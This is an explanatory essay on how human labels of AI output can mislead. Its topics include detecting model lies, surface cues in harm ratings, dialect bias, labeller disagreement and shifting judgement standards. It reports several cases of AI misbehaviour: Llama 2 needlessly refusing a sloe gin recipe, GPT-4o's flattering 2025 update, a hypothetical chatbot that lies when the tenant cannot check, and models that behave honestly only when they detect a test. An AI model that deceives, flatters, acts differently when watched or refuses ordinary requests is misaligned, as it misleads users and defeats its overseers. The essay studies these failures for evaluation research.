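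If the labels used to train and test a probe mix up lying with acting, the probe may learn to detect acting. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had detected almost perfectly when a model with a deliberately planted flaw was writing bad code. The method did little better than guessing on their own models, which had become misleading without anyone planning it.

Smith and colleagues see more promise in changing the situation and observing how the model responds. Suppose a letting agency's chatbot tells a tenant that an engineer serviced her boiler last month, although it has just opened a maintenance log that shows no visit. An auditor could rerun the conversation with a log that does show a visit. If the chatbot says the same thing whatever the log contains, it is probably repeating a stock phrase. The auditor could then return to the original log and mention that the tenant has a copy.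 Suppose the chatbot makes the false claim in 80 of 100 runs when the tenant can't check it, but in only 5 of 100 when she can. That looks much more like the poker player than the dog. The auditor would still need to try other wordings, because the chatbot might only have learnt to be careful when the word "copy" appears.

### Is behaviour enough?

The auditor may not need to mention beliefs at all. If she has run the conversation in hundreds of versions and knows when the chatbot makes false claims, she seems to know everything the agency needs. Smith and colleagues say that leaving beliefs out might be more useful in practice. For example, developers can measure and reduce flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update in 2025, without deciding what the model intends.

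The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. On this view, the auditor's hundreds of versions are evidence about the chatbot's beliefs, and she doesn't also have to find a sentence inside it. The versions may leave some questions open because there is no further fact to discover. If I say I left my keycard at home, there may be no answer to whether I believe it is on the bed or merely somewhere in the bedroom.

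But the auditor can't test every situation, so she needs a way to predict what the chatbot will do in the rest. Knowing that "it makes false claims about boilers" tells her very little about what it will say on other subjects. She can predict a good deal more from "it says whatever will stop the tenant complaining, provided she can't check", which mentions a goal and a belief. Behaviour is an especially poor guide if the chatbot can detect when it is being tested, because a chatbot with the goal of deceiving people would have a reason to be honest in all hundred runs.

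The right label therefore depends on its purpose. The tenant has no heating, so the agency should correct the message whether the chatbot was lying, acting or confused. A labeller can mark it "false, and likely to mislead" after checking only the log and how a tenant would understand the message. But an auditor who wants to know whether the chatbot will make a similar false claim about a missing gas safety certificate has to find out why it made the one about the boiler.

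## Do labellers respond to harm or to its surface cues?

Someone asked an image generator for "red paint over man sleeping" and got a picture of a man covered in red. When people rated the picture for safety, 28 ticked a box for violent content and 4 ticked "not harmful". One wrote that "without the explanations people will think its blood stains". The raters had the explanation, because they saw the request with the picture, but most still called it violent. They may have meant that it looks violent, or that it would upset anyone who took the paint for blood. Or they may have been responding only to the redness, which is a surface cue.

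### Comments on a thousand pictures

The example comes from *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a Google study that used 1,000 generated pictures, together with the requests that produced them, from a collection meant to expose harmful output. The 637 participants varied in gender, age and ethnicity, and each rated about 50 pictures. They used a five-point scale to rate how harmful or offensive each picture was to them and would be to others. Then they ticked reasons, such as violence, sexual content or stereotypes, and could add a comment.

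The raters left 5,372 comments, about one for every six ratings. A third of the raters never commented, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, together at least a third of the total. The comments are therefore better evidence about those who commented often than about the rest.

Some raters treated bad drawing as a kind of harm, although nobody had asked them to judge image quality. They called disfigured faces "disturbing", and one rater thought that a distorted face was "indicative of pain". Another rater wrote that a different picture wasn't harmful at all because the man just had "a bit of a distorted face". Raters also added details that the pictures didn't show. Some took unidentified flags to be American, and others made up a story to explain an animal on a road.

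Wang and colleagues don't count how many ratings distortion changed, and they couldn't have worked it out from the raters' comments. A rater may mark a picture as harmful because of a smeared mouth without realising it, or mention the mouth when she would have marked the picture as harmful anyway. Researchers could find out by repairing the faces and giving the original and repaired pictures to different raters. If the repaired pictures got lower harm ratings, and the repair had changed nothing else, distortion would be the reason.

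The answer matters to anyone who uses such ratings to compare image generators. Suppose a new model draws faces properly but is just as likely as the old one to draw a man being beaten when asked. Raters might score it as safer because its harmless pictures are no longer frightening.

The raters often judged the prompt too, although the instructions asked about the picture. One wrote that the picture wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Wang and colleagues think that nudity sometimes drew attention away from stereotypes because it is easier to recognise. This didn't always happen, since 19 raters ticked sexual content and 18 ticked stereotypes for a picture of a secretary sitting on a table.

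### Moral reasons

Many of the raters' comments were about something other than the blood, nudity and strange faces we would expect if they responded only to surface cues. One rater, looking at pictures for "signs of an early pregnancy", objected that they favoured one ethnicity when the request hadn't specified any. She could make this complaint about unfairness only by thinking about what the generator had left out.

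To estimate how common such reasoning was, Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to check the comments and requests for six kinds of moral concern. They detected at least one in 24.4% of the comments and 7.0% of the requests. Comments that expressed concern about care, equality or purity tended to accompany higher harm ratings.

These figures are rough. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on Reddit posts that trained people had already labelled, it found only 42% of the posts about care and 20% of those about purity. Most of the posts it labelled as about purity weren't. Wang and colleagues also describe the task as pushing raters towards neutrality, but raters were instructed to draw on their own values and experiences, so it isn't surprising that they did.

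### Harmful to whom?

On average, 79% of the raters thought the pictures would be more harmful to others than to themselves, and 11% thought the opposite. The gap was usually small, and its size varied between demographic groups. Only about a quarter of raters rated the harm to others more than half a point higher than the harm to themselves.

A rater who says how a picture affects other people is predicting their reaction rather than reporting her own. She may know nothing about them, so she has to guess what they will notice. One rater commented that most people "would assume blood" when they saw the red paint. She knew it was paint, but this surface cue could still have raised her rating because she expected it to mislead others.

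Her prediction may be right, but nobody checked. On a scale from 0 to 4, men rated harm to others at 1.13 on average and harm to themselves at 0.77. Women's averages were 1.21 and 0.98. If "others" meant people like their fellow raters, the raters overestimated how much the pictures would bother those people. But the question asked how "any other people" would react, and some raters may have been thinking of the person most likely to be hurt. A developer who asks only whether a picture is harmful gets a mixture of these answers and can't separate them afterwards.

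### The sound of a correct answer

Surface cues can also hide a fault. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and his co-authors carefully checked a smaller set themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to help, they got these results:

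| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. Judging by the rate at which the researchers found errors, about eleven assertive answers contained a factual error for every one that the crowdworkers flagged.

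The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone and knew what they expected to find. The models also wrote a new answer each time, so more than the tone changed. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. A better test would take one answer, rewrite it in both tones without changing its claims, and count the errors people find in each version. The models are long out of date, but the finding is about the people who rated their answers.

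A general impression can also affect a specific judgement. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written to a different request. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but did not make its facts any less true, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in it.

Other people rated the overall quality of the answers. They preferred longer answers, until repetition became a problem, and the answers they rated highly tended to be assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Good answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. Either way, a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward length and confidence. Hosking and colleagues found some sign of this in Llama 2, which people rated as more assertive than other models whose answers were equally good. They call the evidence preliminary, because the models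 differed in more than their training on human feedback.

### The same tweet with a note about dialect

In an older experiment, reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) kept the surface cue the same and changed what the labellers knew. They had noticed that crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet offensive if it contained words typical of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In the dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", but a labeller who doesn't know this may take it for an insult.

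Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of crowdworkers rate 1,351 selected tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw a note about its dialect, and a third was told to think about the author's likely race. Labellers who saw only the tweet judged that it could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English. This fell to 33.1% with the note about dialect and 30.1% with the instruction about race. Labellers said the tweet offended them personally in 26.9% of ratings when they saw only the tweet, 23.2% with the note and 18.0% with the instruction, though only the drop to 18.0% was statistically reliable.

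All three groups saw the same words, so many of the original labels must have depended on what the labellers had assumed about the words. It is harder to tell which labels were right, because three-quarters of the crowdworkers were white and, as Sap and colleagues mention, some may have changed their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling labellers about an author can encourage their biases instead of suppressing them.

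Researchers could test for politeness by including clearly abusive tweets in the dialect, such as a threat to a named person. If the note about dialect helps labellers understand the harmless tweets, it should make little difference to their ratings of the threat. If it lowers those ratings as much as it lowers the ratings of harmless tweets, the labellers are probably being lenient towards anyone who writes in the dialect.

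### Watching people read

Labellers can't always say which words influenced them, so some researchers have recorded their eye movements. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of 43 people reading 90 German sentences about women. After each sentence, they rated how hateful it was and how certain they felt.

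Readers' eyes stopped more often on sentences they later rated as more hateful, but also on sentences they felt less certain about. So if a reader spends a long time on a sentence, we can't tell whether she finds it hateful or hard to judge. No measure of gaze predicted how far a reader's rating would differ from other people's.

Alaçam and colleagues also added eye-movement data to a model that predicted each reader's labels. Its score rose from 0.57 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. A model already trained on other hate speech data improved only from 0.68 to 0.69. Eye movements therefore contain some information about how a person will label a sentence, but they don't show whether the label is correct.

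The statistical analysis of gaze used totals and averages for each sentence, but to learn about surface cues, we would need to know which words the readers looked at. Suppose a sentence begins with an insult and ends by showing that the writer is quoting someone else. If the people who call it hateful mostly dwell on the insult and skim the rest, they are probably relying on the cue. If they read the ending as carefully as everyone else, they may have understood that it was a quotation and objected anyway.

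Some of the sentences contain no obvious cue. "Women have significantly higher pain tolerance" was meant to be neutral and "Women have a significantly lower will to assert themselves" was meant to be hateful, but they have nearly the same form and neither contains a swear word. A reader who finds only the second hateful must be judging it by its meaning.

### When the cue and the harm come apart

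Most labellers probably respond to both harm and surface cues, and their overall accuracy doesn't always show how much they rely on the cues. In an invented example, labellers judge 2,000 messages, half of which are harmful. A swear word, the surface cue, appears in 90% of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | With a swear word | Without a swear word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 messages, 95% flagged | 100 messages, 55% flagged |
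| Harmless | 100 messages, 45% flagged | 900 messages, 5% flagged |

The labellers get 1,820 messages right, or 91%. But they do hardly better than chance on the 200 messages that are either harmful without a swear word or harmless with one, getting 110 right, or 55%.

The labellers respond to both harm and swear words. Among messages with a swear word, they flag 95% of the harmful ones and 45% of the harmless ones. Harm therefore raises the chance of a flag by 50 percentage points, and it does so by the same amount in messages without a swear word. A swear word raises the chance by 40 points, whether or not the message is harmful.

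A filter that flagged every message with a swear word would get 1,800 messages right, or 90%, but it would get all 200 difficult messages wrong. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy might think the company didn't need people to read the messages.

The 91% accuracy also depends on the mix of messages. If the same labellers moved to a forum where swearing and harm went together in only 60% of messages, they would be right 79% of the time. They would be just as skilled, but more of the messages would be the kind they find hard.

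### What a model learns from these labels

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the 2,000 labels. If it learns only to detect the swear word, it will match 90% of the labels. If it learns to recognise harm perfectly, it will match 91%, because it will disagree with the labellers wherever they are wrong. Recognising harm therefore improves the match by only one percentage point, and it is much harder to learn than detecting a swear word.

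In 2019, Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on 24,783 tweets that other researchers had collected by searching for terms from a list of hate speech. Crowdworkers had labelled more than three-quarters of these tweets offensive. Among tweets that labellers had not called offensive, the classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. This could happen if labellers had called most of the tweets in African American English offensive.

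Sap and colleagues measured those mistakes against the crowdworkers' own labels, so the classifier seems to have relied on dialect even more than the crowdworkers did. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers predicted abuse more often in African American English.

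Better labels wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier may learn a false connection between dialect and abuse even if every label is right. In the example with 2,000 messages, a classifier that looked only for the swear word would still match 90% of perfect labels. It would need enough of the 200 difficult messages in its training data to learn that the word isn't what matters.

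According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that names for groups of people can likewise become false signals of toxicity if they appear too often in the abusive examples used for training. A classifier trained on text where "gay" appears mostly in insults might flag a man's comment that he is gay. Dixon and colleagues proposed testing for this with specially written sentences in which only the word for the group changes.

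Newer systems can still make both kinds of mistake. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) gives two examples from a comparison model. One post called something "violence wrapped in hate speech" and added a hashtag supporting transgender rights. The model labelled it homophobic hate speech, although the writer was condemning hatred. Another post read "Crying inside weeds in the white roses again". Labellers had marked it as racist, taking the roses to stand for white people and the weeds for everyone else, but the model treated it as a remark about flowers. The labellers may have had other evidence, since the paper deals with posts that combine words and pictures. From the words alone, the post could be about gardening, and someone who finds racism in it may be reacting to the word "white".

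A chatbot can make a similar mistake about a request. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, which involves steeping berries in gin with sugar, it warned that this might be illegal and that some recipes contained toxic ingredients, and advised against trying it without proper knowledge. The same model agreed to give a recipe when the researchers told it to sound authoritative, so it had no firm rule against giving one. We can't tell whether the warning came from human labels, because the model's standard instructions also told it to avoid harmful and illegal content. Raters in the study marked answers down more for refusing a reasonable request than for any other fault.

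An auditor could test whether a chatbot refuses because of a request's wording or its danger by asking harmless questions that sound violent, such as how to shoot a wedding in poor light and how to kill a frozen program. She would also need harmful requests that sound innocent, such as a man asking which of his grandmother's tablets he could stir into her tea without her noticing. A chatbot that answered all three questions would do well on a test of needless refusals, and the auditor would learn only from the question about the tablets that it also answers harmful requests.

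### Some cues are good evidence

A labeller who ignored surface cues would often judge harm less accurately, as the lens model implies. In the invented example, 90% of the messages with a swear word are harmful, so the word is a good reason to suspect harm. Sometimes the cue is also part of the harm. A slur can hurt the person it is aimed at even if the speaker didn't know what it meant, and a picture that looks bloody can frighten a child even if the blood is paint.

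To decide whether a cue is valid, we need to measure how often harm accompanies it without relying on the labels in question. Hosking and colleagues' own checks suggest that complex language was a useful cue to accuracy, because 18.6% of the answers written in it contained factual errors, compared with 25.0% of those in simple language. The crowdworkers made little use of this cue and instead trusted an assertive tone, which went with more errors.

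A cue can also be valid overall but misleading for some of the people it affects. Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages with a certain word are harmful when strangers send them, but only 5 of 100 are harmful when members of a football team send them to each other. A labeller who marks every message with the word as harmful will be right about 82% of the 1,100 messages but wrong about 95 of the team's 100. To notice this, an employer has to check the cue separately for each group of senders. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes racial differences in labellers' hate speech ratings as differences in which cues go with a high rating.

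Even a valid cue should usually matter less once a labeller has better evidence. She uses the cue well if seeing the word leads her to read the whole conversation, but she gives it too much weight if she learns there that the team was joking and still flags the message. Her employer could test for this by showing some labellers the original conversation and others a version with a milder word. If nobody in the team minds the original word, both groups should give the same labels.

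Some recent projects have labellers record cues. For *ParsHate* (2026), three native speakers labelled each of 10,000 Persian tweets. They marked any hatred as explicit, usually because of an openly hateful word, or implicit, for example because of sarcasm or a historical reference. They also highlighted the shortest passage that justified the label. Labellers for *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) similarly marked the fewest words needed to convey the moral meaning of an Instagram comment.

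The word a labeller highlights as her reason may not be what influenced her. Researchers can test whether it matters by replacing the word, showing the new version to someone else and seeing whether the label changes. They can also use *ParsHate*'s labels to compare how well a classifier finds hatred with and without an obvious cue. They would still need to pick out the harmless tweets that contain hateful words, because the labellers marked tweets as explicit or implicit only if they had judged them hateful.

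An auditor who wants to know what her labellers respond to should therefore test them on 50 messages from each cell of the table rather than on a random sample. A random 200 of the 2,000 messages would include only about 20 that were harmful without a swear word or harmless with one. Before she could draw the balanced sample, someone would have to establish from the full conversations which messages were harmful. On that sample, the labellers would be right about 75% of the time and the swear-word filter 50%, compared with 91% and 90% on a random one.

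## What does it show when labellers disagree?

A woman posts a photograph of herself trying on wedding dresses, and her mother comments, "You'd look lovely if you lost a few pounds before June." Three of five labellers call the comment cruel, and two say it isn't. Developers usually record "cruel" and drop the other two answers, but the split could have at least four causes. Some of the labellers may have been careless. The two who said no may have missed cruelty that was there, or the three who said yes may have seen cruelty that wasn't. The labellers may hold different moral beliefs, for example about how frank a mother should be. Or the comment may be a borderline case with no single right label.

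### Telling the reasons apart

Carelessness is the easiest cause to test for. The employer can mix the comment into the same five people's work a month later, along with some items that have obvious answers. A labeller who clicks at random will often contradict her earlier answers. One who ticks "not cruel" for everything will be consistent, but she will get the obviously cruel items wrong.

If the two labellers missed something, pointing it out should change their answers. Suppose the employer shows everyone the mother's last eight comments, all of which mention her daughter's weight. If the two now say "cruel" and nobody else changes their answer, they had probably missed the cruelty without knowing it, like people who are blind to an aspect. If they instead read all eight comments and reply that a good mother says these things because nobody else will, that would suggest a difference in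 moral beliefs. They should then also be more forgiving of a blunt coach or a blunt doctor, and a questionnaire about frankness should have predicted their labels.

Showing that an item has no right label is harder. The best evidence would be that careful people with similar values read the whole conversation, still disagree, and accept that the other answer is reasonable. Even then, they may disagree only because the question is ambiguous. "Cruel" can mean that the mother wanted to hurt her daughter or that she didn't care whether she did. If the employer asked about each separately, the five labellers might agree.

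Perceptualists will naturally suspect that a labeller missed something, and inferentialists will look for different premises, though neither is limited to that explanation. Werner can also attribute the split to different moral beliefs, since he thinks they may shape what people see. An inferentialist can say that the two who answered no lacked a premise about the mother's other comments. The employer cares more about why the labellers disagreed, because the reason determines whether he should replace someone, show her more of the conversation, or decide whose values the labels should reflect.

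### Offensive to whom?

Some disagreements clearly follow people's values. In *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026) chose 212 controversial topics and wrote neutral sentences about each, saying, for example, that someone approves of pornography or stops others from watching it. They recruited Americans from four groups: committed Christians, conservatives, liberals and people who care about the environment. Five people from each group judged each sentence. They imagined overhearing it said about a friend who shared their values and decided whether it was offensive, and the majority view became the group's label. Of the 2,532 sentences, 1,339 were labelled offensive by at least one group, but only 152 by all four.

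Carelessness can't explain much of this disagreement. When new panels from each group judged 200 of the sentences, they agreed with the original panels fairly well (at least 0.61 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The differences also followed a pattern. People tended to take offence when a sentence linked their friend to something they disliked, or set the friend against something they liked. Liberals were offended by 62.7% of the sentences about preventing others from doing something, compared with 22.9% for Christians.

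The groups therefore seem to share a rule, roughly that it is insulting to say a friend supports something bad, but to differ over what is bad. This is what an inferentialist would expect. But it isn't clear that the groups disagree. If a sentence would offend a Christian on her friend's behalf but wouldn't offend a liberal on his, both have answered correctly. The researchers also picked topics that divide these groups, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often ordinary posts divide them.

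In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people in 21 countries each rate 40 real online comments, all in English, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". With the lowest point counted as 0, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of East Asian countries to 1.19 in Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. Their ratings still differed between regions, though somewhat less, so the differences can't all come from different understandings of the word "offensive".

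Individual differences explained 39.5% of the variation in how offensive people rated comments, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that moral values matter far more than geography. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, people who scored one point above their country's average for concern about harm rated comments only 0.14 points more offensive. Much of the 39.5% could reflect how people use the rating scale rather than their values, because some save the top for the worst thing they can imagine and others use it freely.

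Some of the disagreement could come from carelessness. The researchers removed anyone who failed a check based on five plainly harmless items, but a person who marked everything "not offensive" without reading it would have passed.

In the United States, *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection* (Schöpke‐Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill, 2025) examined how people's backgrounds influence their labels by having 2,180 people judge whether 101 social media comments were harmful. Religious and party affiliations made the most difference, followed by political ideology, then identities such as age, gender and race. This fits the idea that people start from different moral beliefs, since churches and parties teach beliefs. But church members may also notice an insult that outsiders miss, because they know that people use a harmless-looking phrase against them.

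### Predicting one person's labels

Researchers can study these differences only if a dataset keeps each person's answer. D3code, the public dataset from the 21-country study, does this, as does an older collection of 35,108 tweets. Three to eight of that collection's 23 trained labellers marked each tweet for moral concerns such as care and fairness, or their opposites, such as harm and cheating, and they often disagreed. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used these tweets in *Learning Moral Diversity* to test whether a program can predict how a particular person will label a tweet.

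Of three versions of the program, the one that had no information about who was labelling scored 62.6 out of 100. The second could also learn how much each labeller favoured each label in general, and it scored 66.8. The third learnt how each labeller responded to the content of the tweets and scored 72.8. Knowing who was labelling wouldn't have helped if people had disagreed only because they sometimes clicked the wrong box.

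Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement reflects people's perspectives and isn't just noise. But labels can be predictable without reflecting a moral perspective. The researchers tried replacing the second version's learned preferences with a simple count of how often each labeller used each label, and the count worked about as well. A labeller who rarely ticks "care" because they skim is as predictable as one who has thought about care and rarely finds it.

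Two of the labellers, who had worked on similar tweets, provide better evidence. Both tended to mark harm readily and care sparingly, but one marked fairness less often than average and the other marked it more often. Skimming is unlikely to produce this pattern. But the researchers had no information about the labellers' politics or values, so they couldn't check whether these explained it.

The third version was also the worst at predicting the single label that developers get by combining everyone's answers. This is partly because the researchers had it predict all 23 people's answers, even for kinds of tweet that some of them had never labelled. Still, a program that predicts the combined label well may be poor at predicting what any particular person thinks.

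### Five people, one mistake

Combining labellers' answers removes some errors. Suppose five labellers answer yes or no, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single labeller.

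An employer who looked only at agreement would choose the worse team. Labellers who share every mistake agree on every item, while any two labellers on the independent team agree on only 58% of items. Real teams fall between the two, because people share some biases, such as trusting an assertive tone.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single labeller when most people are wrong. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review recognised 47% of lies. If five such judges made unrelated mistakes, their majority would recognise only 44%. It would recognise 70% of true statements, compared with 61% for one judge, so the vote would mostly strengthen the judges' tendency to believe people.

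People can agree on which faces look threatening without being accurate about who is dangerous. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on changing standards that used computer-generated faces other people had rated. The researchers blended the most threatening faces with the least threatening to make a range. Students then saw each face for half a second and said whether the person was a threat. Their answers broadly followed the earlier ratings, but the faces didn't belong to real people, so no answer about who was dangerous could have been correct.

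The students may well have been right that some faces *looked* threatening. If the label records only how a face looks, their agreement is good evidence that it is correct. It would be a mistake to use the same label as a record of danger. Similarly, if every customer immediately thinks that Väyrynen's used-car salesman has an untrustworthy face, we learn how his face strikes people. To learn whether such snap judgements are accurate, we would need to show customers photographs of many salesmen, some of whom had been caught winding back the mileage on their cars. The customers could agree almost perfectly about these photographs and still pick out the cheats no better than chance.

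### What "correct" means when nobody knows the answer

Researchers face the same problem when they compare people with language models. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) uses more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 people gave to tweets, Reddit comments and extracts from news stories. The labels record whether a text expresses a moral concern such as care or loyalty, not whether it is harmful. According to the paper, people missed these concerns 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.4% for three language models. The models more often found concerns that weren't there (16.1%, compared with 10.1% for people). Kozminski University's article about the research, *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?*, calls the people's misses "blind spots".

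But nobody had an independent record of which texts expressed which concerns. Skorski and Landowska inferred this from the labels, using a statistical method that estimates each labeller's reliability and the probable right answers at the same time. They added each language model as one more labeller, so the model's own answers influenced what counted as correct.

Invented figures close to the paper's averages illustrate how much this might matter. Suppose a fifth of texts express care, and people notice it in half of those and mistakenly find it in a tenth of the rest. If one person out of three ticks "care", there is a 28% chance that the text expresses it. Now add a model that notices care in 80% of the texts that express it and mistakenly finds it in 16% of the others. If the model ticks "care", the chance rises to 66%, so the model is probably right and the two people who didn't tick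 it probably missed something. If the model doesn't tick "care", the chance falls to 8%, so the model is probably right again. The news extracts had only about 1.3 human labels each on average, so the model's answer would often have been one of just two.

The same researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion shortly before. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) counted a moral concern as present if any labeller had ticked it, and found that language models often overlooked moral content. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the Reddit comments that counted as being about sanctity, compared with 7.9% in the later paper. The instructions to the model may also have changed, but the counting rule must account for much of the difference, because if one tick is enough, a labeller's mistaken tick counts as something the model missed.

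Skorski and Landowska also had an independent expert look at posts in which a model had found far more moral content than people had. The expert sided with the model in most cases, which is some evidence that people miss moral content. However, the expert saw only posts chosen because the model had found more, so the check couldn't show what the model missed. One post asked whether Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". Nobody had ticked any concern, while Claude ticked care, fairness and authority. The writer may have cared about the Algerians or just disliked their president, and the post may not contain enough to settle which.

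### When harm becomes rare

A labeller can also come to disagree with her own earlier judgments. Levari and colleagues had 48 students judge 800 of the computer-generated faces each. For some students, half of the faces came from the threatening end of the range throughout. For the others, this share began to fall after the first 200 faces and eventually reached 6%. By the end, these students were judging faces to be threats that they would not have judged to be threats at the start. The judgments of the students whose mix stayed the same didn't shift.

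In another experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Some were clearly unethical, such as having people lick frozen faeces. Others were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it is a remedy for itching. When the clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

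The same thing happened with dots that ranged from purple to blue, even when the researchers told students to be consistent and offered them money for it. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue. The researchers tried the payment and the reversal only with dots, so we don't know whether ethical judgements would respond the same way.

An older theory, range-frequency theory, may explain the change. It holds that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by how it ranks among the other items. When the worst items become scarce, a mildly bad one outranks more of what a person has recently seen, so it seems worse. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments that reproduced the colour result, and finds that the theory can predict the size of the effect.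 In *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), Levari applies the theory to his own results.

The change occurs both with colours, which people see, and with written proposals, which they have to think about, so it doesn't tell us whether people perceive cruelty or infer it. In the later colour research, people also rated how similar the colours were without sorting them into blue and purple, and these ratings changed with the mix too. The mix may therefore affect how colours look as well as how people use the word "blue". We would need a similar experiment with cruel and harmless remarks to know whether the mix affects how cruel they seem.

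In a related 2022 study, Devine and colleagues had 419 young women judge pictures of bodies, and the women called more in-between bodies overweight as thin ones became more common. Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 women and didn't reliably find the effect. It blames the original design, in which the bodies people were most likely to change their minds about hardly appeared once thin ones became common. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* mentions other findings that suggest social context affects whether the change occurs. FORRT, a project that promotes replication, lists the 2018 paper as one to repeat, and a researcher is looking for collaborators. The colour result seems solid, but the results for faces and proposals need the same kind of testing.

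If they hold up, they matter a great deal to someone labelling for a whole shift. Suppose half of the first 1,000 posts a labeller sees are harmful. She flags all 500, along with 2% of the harmless ones, making 510. Then her employer installs a filter, and only 60 of the next 1,000 posts are harmful. She flags all of these, but now also 15% of the harmless ones, making 201. Harmful posts have fallen by 88% and her flags by only 61%, so the filter looks less effective than it is. (This assumes her first standard was the right one. She may have been too lenient in the morning, with so much worse to compare things with.)

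The posts each labeller had just seen could also explain the split over the mother's comment. One may have reached it after an hour of beatings and death threats, and the other after an hour of holiday photographs. They could be equally careful, notice the same things and share the same values, and still give different answers. The employer could test this by showing each of them the comment again after an hour of the posts the other had seen.

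## Should labellers judge at a glance or by written criteria?

The five labellers who split over the mother's comment about her daughter's weight may all have answered correctly, depending on what their employer asked. If he asked whether the comment struck them as cruel, each only had to report an opinion. But if he asked whether it broke a written rule against demeaning remarks about people's bodies, either the three who said yes or the two who said no were wrong.

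*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labels, which record labellers' own judgements, from prescriptive labels, which record how a written rule applies, whether or not the labeller agrees with it. Descriptive labels work like a survey. A researcher can use them to find out which groups consider a post hateful, and a developer can use them to estimate how many users would accept a system's decision. A company needs prescriptive labels to train a classifier that enforces its content policy. Because the rule is written down, outsiders can also read it and object to it.

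In a survey, disagreement between labellers may be what the researcher wants to know, so replacing five answers with the majority's loses information. When labellers are applying a rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that the rule is unclear, and the employer should find out which. Röttger and colleagues complain that labellers for many datasets get a brief definition and fill in the rest from their own opinions, so the labels are neither a proper survey nor a consistent application of a rule.

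To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 British crowdworkers label the same 200 tweets, on which three earlier labellers had split two to one. One group of 20 answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, and could consult detailed guidelines. A third group answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition.

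Two people in the first group gave the same answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15, so much of the agreement in the first and third groups could be due to chance. Asking about "criteria" therefore made little difference until people had detailed ones. But people could agree with each other even if the guidelines described hate speech badly.

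Whether labellers give their own opinion or apply a rule is also separate from how quickly they answer. A labeller can spend an hour forming an opinion of a comment, and an experienced moderator can apply a familiar rule at a glance.

### A feeling that something was off

The main argument for recording first impressions is that trained people notice patterns they can't describe, as the nurses did with infected babies. A labeller who is only allowed to tick boxes can't report such a pattern.

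In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. It also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to the company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch felt that this one was slightly off.

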